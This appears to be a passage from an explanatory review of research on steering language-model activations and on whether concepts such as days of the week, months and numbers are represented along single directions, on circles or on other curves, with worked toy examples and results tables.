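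A well-chosen strength also can't make up for a poor direction. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Qwen-2.5-7B lost about half of its correct answers under both adaptive methods, which scored −0.49 and −0.51. The fixed pushes scored 0.04 and 0.07, presumably because they were too weak to have much effect.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested the simplest combination of reading and steering, in which a probe decides only whether to push. They asked the same versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma as in their other experiments 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, with a prompt that allowed the answer "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer, choosing the most likely token at every step, and five more by random sampling. The models declined to answer 57 to 78% of the questions and answered 11 to 21% correctly.

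An uncertain error is a question for which all six answers failed and at most two of the five samples repeated the wrong main answer. In a confident error, at least four samples repeated the wrong main answer. These labels describe how consistently a model answers, not whether it knows the fact.

The steering vector was the average hidden state on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average on questions with at least one. Since the models declined most of the questions in the first group, the vector mainly distinguishes questions that a model will decline from ones it will answer correctly. Sadeghi and Becker computed it on one half of the questions and steered the other half, again holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often the models declined to answer.

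| Questions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Questions the model had answered correctly | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The same vector affected uncertain errors about eight times as much as confident ones. A random vector also moved uncertain answers more than confident ones when Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder. An answer that barely beats its alternatives is easy to change, much as Shafran and Geva's formula for small pushes would predict. Compared with the random vector, the steering vector produced many more refusals to guess at the same level of side effect.

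Steering did not help the models recall facts. In a few cases, a model's main answer was wrong but a sampled answer had been correct. Steering corrected 11% of these wrong answers in LLaMA and 3% in the other two models, while a random vector corrected 6 to 9%.

To avoid spoiling correct answers, Sadeghi and Becker then applied a probe to the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They steered only if the probe's score was higher than about 90% of the scores on questions the model had answered correctly. They used the probe for detection and the mean difference for steering, the role each vector was better suited to. They decided in advance that this gate should keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing no more than half as many correct answers as steering without it.

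| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain kept | 65% | 84% | 95% |
| Cost compared with steering every question | 33% | 29% | 80% |
| Passed | no | yes | no |

The failure in Gemma means little, because the model lost only five of its 644 correct answers when every question was steered, and the gate reduced that to four. In LLaMA, no threshold between the 75th and 97.5th percentiles passed, because stricter gates lost too much of the gain and looser ones lost too many correct answers.

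Weakening the push on every question would also preserve correct answers, so the fairer test compares the gate with a weaker ungated push that loses just as many. The gate did better in all three models, though the difference was large only in Qwen. It raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points instead of 25 in LLaMA, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma.

The gate may not need the hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker tried a second gate based on the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. This gate met the rule in LLaMA, where it kept 90% of the gain at 46% of the cost, but failed in Qwen and Gemma.

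The method left most confident errors uncorrected. These errors outnumbered uncertain ones in LLaMA and Gemma, and the probe flagged them 21 to 32 percentage points less often across the three models. Even when Sadeghi and Becker steered every question, few of these answers changed, so a better gate alone would not have fixed most of them.

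## Concepts that need more than one direction

Adjusting the vector's strength at every token still moves all hidden states along the same direction. For some concepts no strength is right, because their values don't lie on a line. The best-studied examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which form circles in the hidden states of several language models.

### Days of the week on a circle

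In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these circles among the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. Training penalises an autoencoder for every direction it uses, so the autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, each covering a small stretch, instead of combining two directions at every point. Engels and colleagues searched for groups of similar directions in three steps.

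1. Group the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each hidden state using only the directions in one group.
3. Plot the rebuilt states along their principal components and look for shapes that don't reduce to separate single directions.

A shape reduces to separate directions if some rotation splits it into coordinates that either vary independently or are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one has to be 0.8 or −0.8. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

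A toy example shows why no single steering vector can shift every day of the week to the next. The seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each later day about 51° further round. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). The table shows the effect of adding this vector to each day, assuming the model reads the day from the angle.

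| Starting day | Angle before | Angle after | Nearest day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 51° | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 51° | 81° | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 103° | 109° | Wednesday |
| Thursday | 154° | 136° | Thursday |
| Friday | 206° | 165° | Thursday |
| Saturday | 257° | 198° | Friday |
| Sunday | 309° | 360° | Monday |

The vector works for three days of the week but moves Friday and Saturday back by one day. Adding a much larger multiple of the vector would turn every day into Wednesday, the day whose direction is closest to the vector's.

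The seven steps from each day's hidden state to the next lead back to the start, so they add up to zero. A researcher who averaged these steps would get the zero vector. Rotating a day's hidden state by 51° moves it to the next day, but the rotation changes each day's hidden state by a different vector.

A linear probe can be accurate without revealing this problem. With w = (1, 0), Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so the probe detects Monday perfectly. Adding w to Thursday's hidden state, (−0.90, 0.43), at strength 0.9 gives (0, 0.43), which is deep inside the circle, where no day lies. At strength 2, the result is (1.10, 0.43), which is outside the circle and closest to Monday. The probe's score rises steadily with strength, although the model doesn't normally produce most of the states along the way.

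### Whether the model uses the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them 49 questions about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143, and GPT-2 got only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has the circles too, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

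In the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe to predict the two coordinates of the starting day or month on its circle. They then replaced these coordinates with those of another day or month and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle, as the toy example assumes.

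So the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't necessarily find the answer by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as a circle, but it answers using ordinary addition. It adds six to August, the eighth month, to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12.

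### Numbers, and the sequences of small recurrent networks

Numbers have a more complex shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the hidden state for a number a as a weighted combination of nine functions:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

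The first function gives a direction along which larger numbers lie further out. Each cosine and sine pair adds a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. On the circle for T = 10, 37 and 47 share a point because they have the same last digit. The circle for T = 2 has only two points for whole numbers, so a single direction can separate odd from even. But adding 1 to a number has to move it one way along that direction if it is even and the opposite way if it is odd.

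To test whether the model uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with a version of the right number's hidden state, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The results below are for GPT-J at the best layer for each method.

| What replaced the hidden state | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real hidden state for the right number | 8.34 |
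| The line and four circles | 7.21 |
| The circles alone | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A version of the formula fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. But it doesn't fully describe how the models represent numbers, since it did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5. The evidence comes from real language models, though only mid-sized ones, and only covers numbers short enough to be one token.

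In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a more radical departure from directions, but in much simpler systems. They trained recurrent networks, which carry one hidden state forward from token to token, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks used magnitude instead of direction to store the token at each position.

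Similarly, the decimal number 3.72 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2, and one can read the 7 only after subtracting the 3. Csordás and colleagues compare the networks' code to an onion because any direction cuts across several of its layers.

Networks with 48 or 64 numbers in the hidden state always used this code, while those with 128 or more gave each position its own linear subspace. Large language models have thousands of numbers per token and can look back at earlier tokens through attention, so they have far less need to pack a sequence this tightly. The result refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about transformers. It also shows a limitation of causal tests, which typically intervene only on directions or subspaces and so could miss an onion representation in a language model.

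### Several directions, a curve, or a change with context

Discussions of these results often mix up three claims that have different consequences for steering.

A concept may be spread over several directions. A place on a map needs two numbers, latitude and longitude, but "ten degrees north" can still be the same vector everywhere. Fixed vectors then work as well as before, though the researcher needs more of them. The strongest evidence for this spreading comes from arithmetic experiments. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the dimensions of the shape they had fitted, the model's addition got worse by about as much as when they removed the number's whole hidden state.

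Another claim is that the concept lies on a curve. The right vector to add then depends on the concept's current value, as it does for Monday and Friday in the toy week. The best evidence for this claim comes from experiments that steer activations along such curves.

The remaining claim is that a concept's direction changes with context, so the right vector to add depends on the rest of the text even when the concept's value is the same. The clearest case is a task in which the prompt defines the concept. Researchers assign arbitrary words to the points of a grid and write a prompt that lists the words along a random walk between neighbouring points. After enough steps, the hidden states of the words take on the structure of the grid.

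In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used this task with a 5 × 5 grid. They could move the model's predictions up or down the grid while barely changing their horizontal position. But another prompt could assign the same words to different points, so nobody could compute the vector for "one step up" in advance.

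Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took thousands of web excerpts that end in the name of a day and made six more versions of each, one for every other day. The hidden states for a given day varied a lot between excerpts, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the radius of the circle that the days form. But the context mostly shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, and the circle kept its orientation. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is therefore much the same in most contexts, even though the vector for "next day" depends on the starting day.

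Some apparent changes with context come only from the researcher's choice of label, such as "black" instead of "mine" in Othello-GPT.

### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, the obvious way to steer it is to move the model's activations along that curve. Wurgaft and colleagues call this manifold steering. For days of the week, it works as follows.

1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the hidden states at layer 28 of 32.
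2. Average the hidden states of all questions with the same answer, which gives seven points.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve through the seven points in calendar order.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, move along the curve and replace the model's hidden state with each point on the way.

For comparison, the researchers moved in a straight line between the same two points. Along the curve, the probability shifted from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

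Over the whole path, they measured how far the output probabilities strayed from the curve formed by the model's ordinary answers. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, without requiring those states to lie on the fitted curve. The states they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

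The gain is about a factor of 2.8 on average, but it applies only to the path. Both methods end at the same point, so the curve helps someone who wants a setting in between, such as an age of 50 on the way from 36 to 91, but not someone who just wants the answer "Friday". The method also needs labelled examples of many values in a known order. Researchers have such examples for age but not for honesty. These tests of language models measured next-word probabilities, so they don't show how well the method would steer longer text.

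For days of the week, it isn't clear that the curve between the points means anything. Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28, which left most of the network to process the change. The output then changed little near each day and switched rapidly between days. Small pushes had the least effect in seven regions, one around each day, which suggests that the model treats the days as seven separate states. Steering at layer 28 may be smooth only because that layer is close to the output.

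Engels and colleagues had found one sign of a continuous circle in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size to those from clock times.

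They then tested whether the position between two days affects the hour that the model predicts in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size along a direction for early or late, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have its own fairly ordinary direction.

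When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the hidden state mostly moved inwards from one of the two days instead of around the circle into the gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the names of the days in the output explain part of the step pattern, and that nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to ages or colours. Wurgaft and colleagues did test one continuous quantity, the position of a car in a simulated valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight path produced blurred images. But this was a small video model, so it remains open whether language models have curves with meaningful points all along them.

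### Using a subspace to clean one vector

A subspace can also improve ordinary steering. The method of Xenos and colleagues, which removed unwanted topic content from a steering vector, uses about 32 directions to construct a single vector. For each concept, it starts from the matrix

A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

Here S measures how far a concept's hidden states lie from the common centre of all the concepts in each direction, and r sets the weight of the other concepts. The method keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the target concept stands out most.

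Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0.5) and the second coordinate tracks topic. Suppose also that the average squared distances from the centre along the two coordinates are 3 and 2 for the target concept, and 1 and 4 for the others. With r = 1, and ignoring any correlation between the coordinates, the diagonal entries of A are 3 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 4 = −2. Keeping only the first direction, which has the larger entry, reduces the mean difference to (1, 0).

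Xenos and colleagues compared the method with six other kinds of steering on three models and four benchmarks, and it came first in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
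| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

On AxBench, the method beat the next-best steering method by 48 to 70% and the mean difference by 75 to 151%, depending on the model, but prompting did better. Some of the gain comes from tuning the number of directions and r separately for each concept. With the same settings for every concept, the method beat all other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

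Human readers broadly agreed with the automatic scores. In a blind comparison with 23 raters, the method beat each alternative on 58 to 67% of the shared instructions. Over 20 turns of conversation with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

The method ultimately adds one fixed vector at one layer, so its success is evidence that a single direction can be enough, at least for these concepts. Much of the apparent failure of single vectors came from estimating them poorly.

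### The cylindrical hypothesis

Even a well-estimated vector works on some texts but not others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this while keeping fixed directions, dropping only the assumption that independent concepts lie at right angles. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must represent some of them with overlapping directions.

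In the cylinder model, the axis for a given text is the vector from its current hidden state to that of a fluent text expressing the target concept. This is the ideal vector to add for that text. It is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A real steering vector comes from other texts, so it usually leans away from the axis. This helps bring out the target concept if the vector leans towards that concept's own perpendicular component, but delays or suppresses it if the vector leans towards those of other concepts.

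Suppose the axis (2, 0) is the sum of the target concept's contribution, (1, 1), and another concept's contribution, (1, −1). A steering vector of (2, 0.5) leans away from the axis towards the target concept. If the two contributions are swapped, the axis is still (2, 0), but the same steering vector leans towards the wrong concept. The axis alone is therefore enough to calculate how far a vector leans away from it, but not to predict whether the lean will help.

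Gao and colleagues report consistent evidence for this structure across 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods. They use it to explain why steering is unreliable, and they don't claim to steer better than a single vector does. Their account of the dependence on context is unusual because the concepts' directions stay the same and only the best route for each text changes.

If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The main uncertainty is how much. Random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so a model can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions with only slight interference between most pairs. Experiments are needed to determine whether the overlap is large enough to make steering fail.

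### What remains of the single direction

These results don't contradict the weak form of the hypothesis, which claims only that some concepts have a direction. Many useful concepts seem to have one. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear results for film-review sentiment, political perspective, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. It lists far fewer counterexamples, including days, months, numbers and the periodic table. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of autoencoder directions in GPT-2 and say it is unclear why they didn't find more multidimensional shapes that were interpretable.

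Even the circles are linear in a broader sense, because the concept occupies a two-dimensional linear subspace, and two dot products recover a day's coordinates on the circle. Engels and colleagues accept this reading and reject only the claim that every concept has a single direction. Yao and colleagues likewise argue that a linear concept may be a line or a larger subspace, so writers have to specify which they mean.

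Critics answer that such a loose claim is hard to test. Lee and colleagues point out that whenever a concept turns out to be curved, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". They counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial fraction of the work they review uses the hypothesis to justify linear methods. If the hypothesis fails for the concept such a paper studies, the paper's measurements are still valid, but there is no longer that reason to expect a linear method to be the right one.

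The small number of known counterexamples is weaker evidence for single directions than it seems. Researchers who try only linear methods can't tell whether a nonlinear one would work better. Most steering studies compare the average activations of two groups of texts, such as honest and dishonest ones. Any two points lie on a straight line, so this comparison can't show whether the concept is represented along a curve.

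Reliable averages for low, medium and high levels of a concept are enough for a first check of whether it follows a straight line. A researcher can compare the step from low to medium with the step from medium to high. If the three averages lie on a straight line, the cosine between the two steps is 1. In the toy week, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbouring steps, and −0.90 between the step from Monday to Tuesday and the one from Thursday to Friday.
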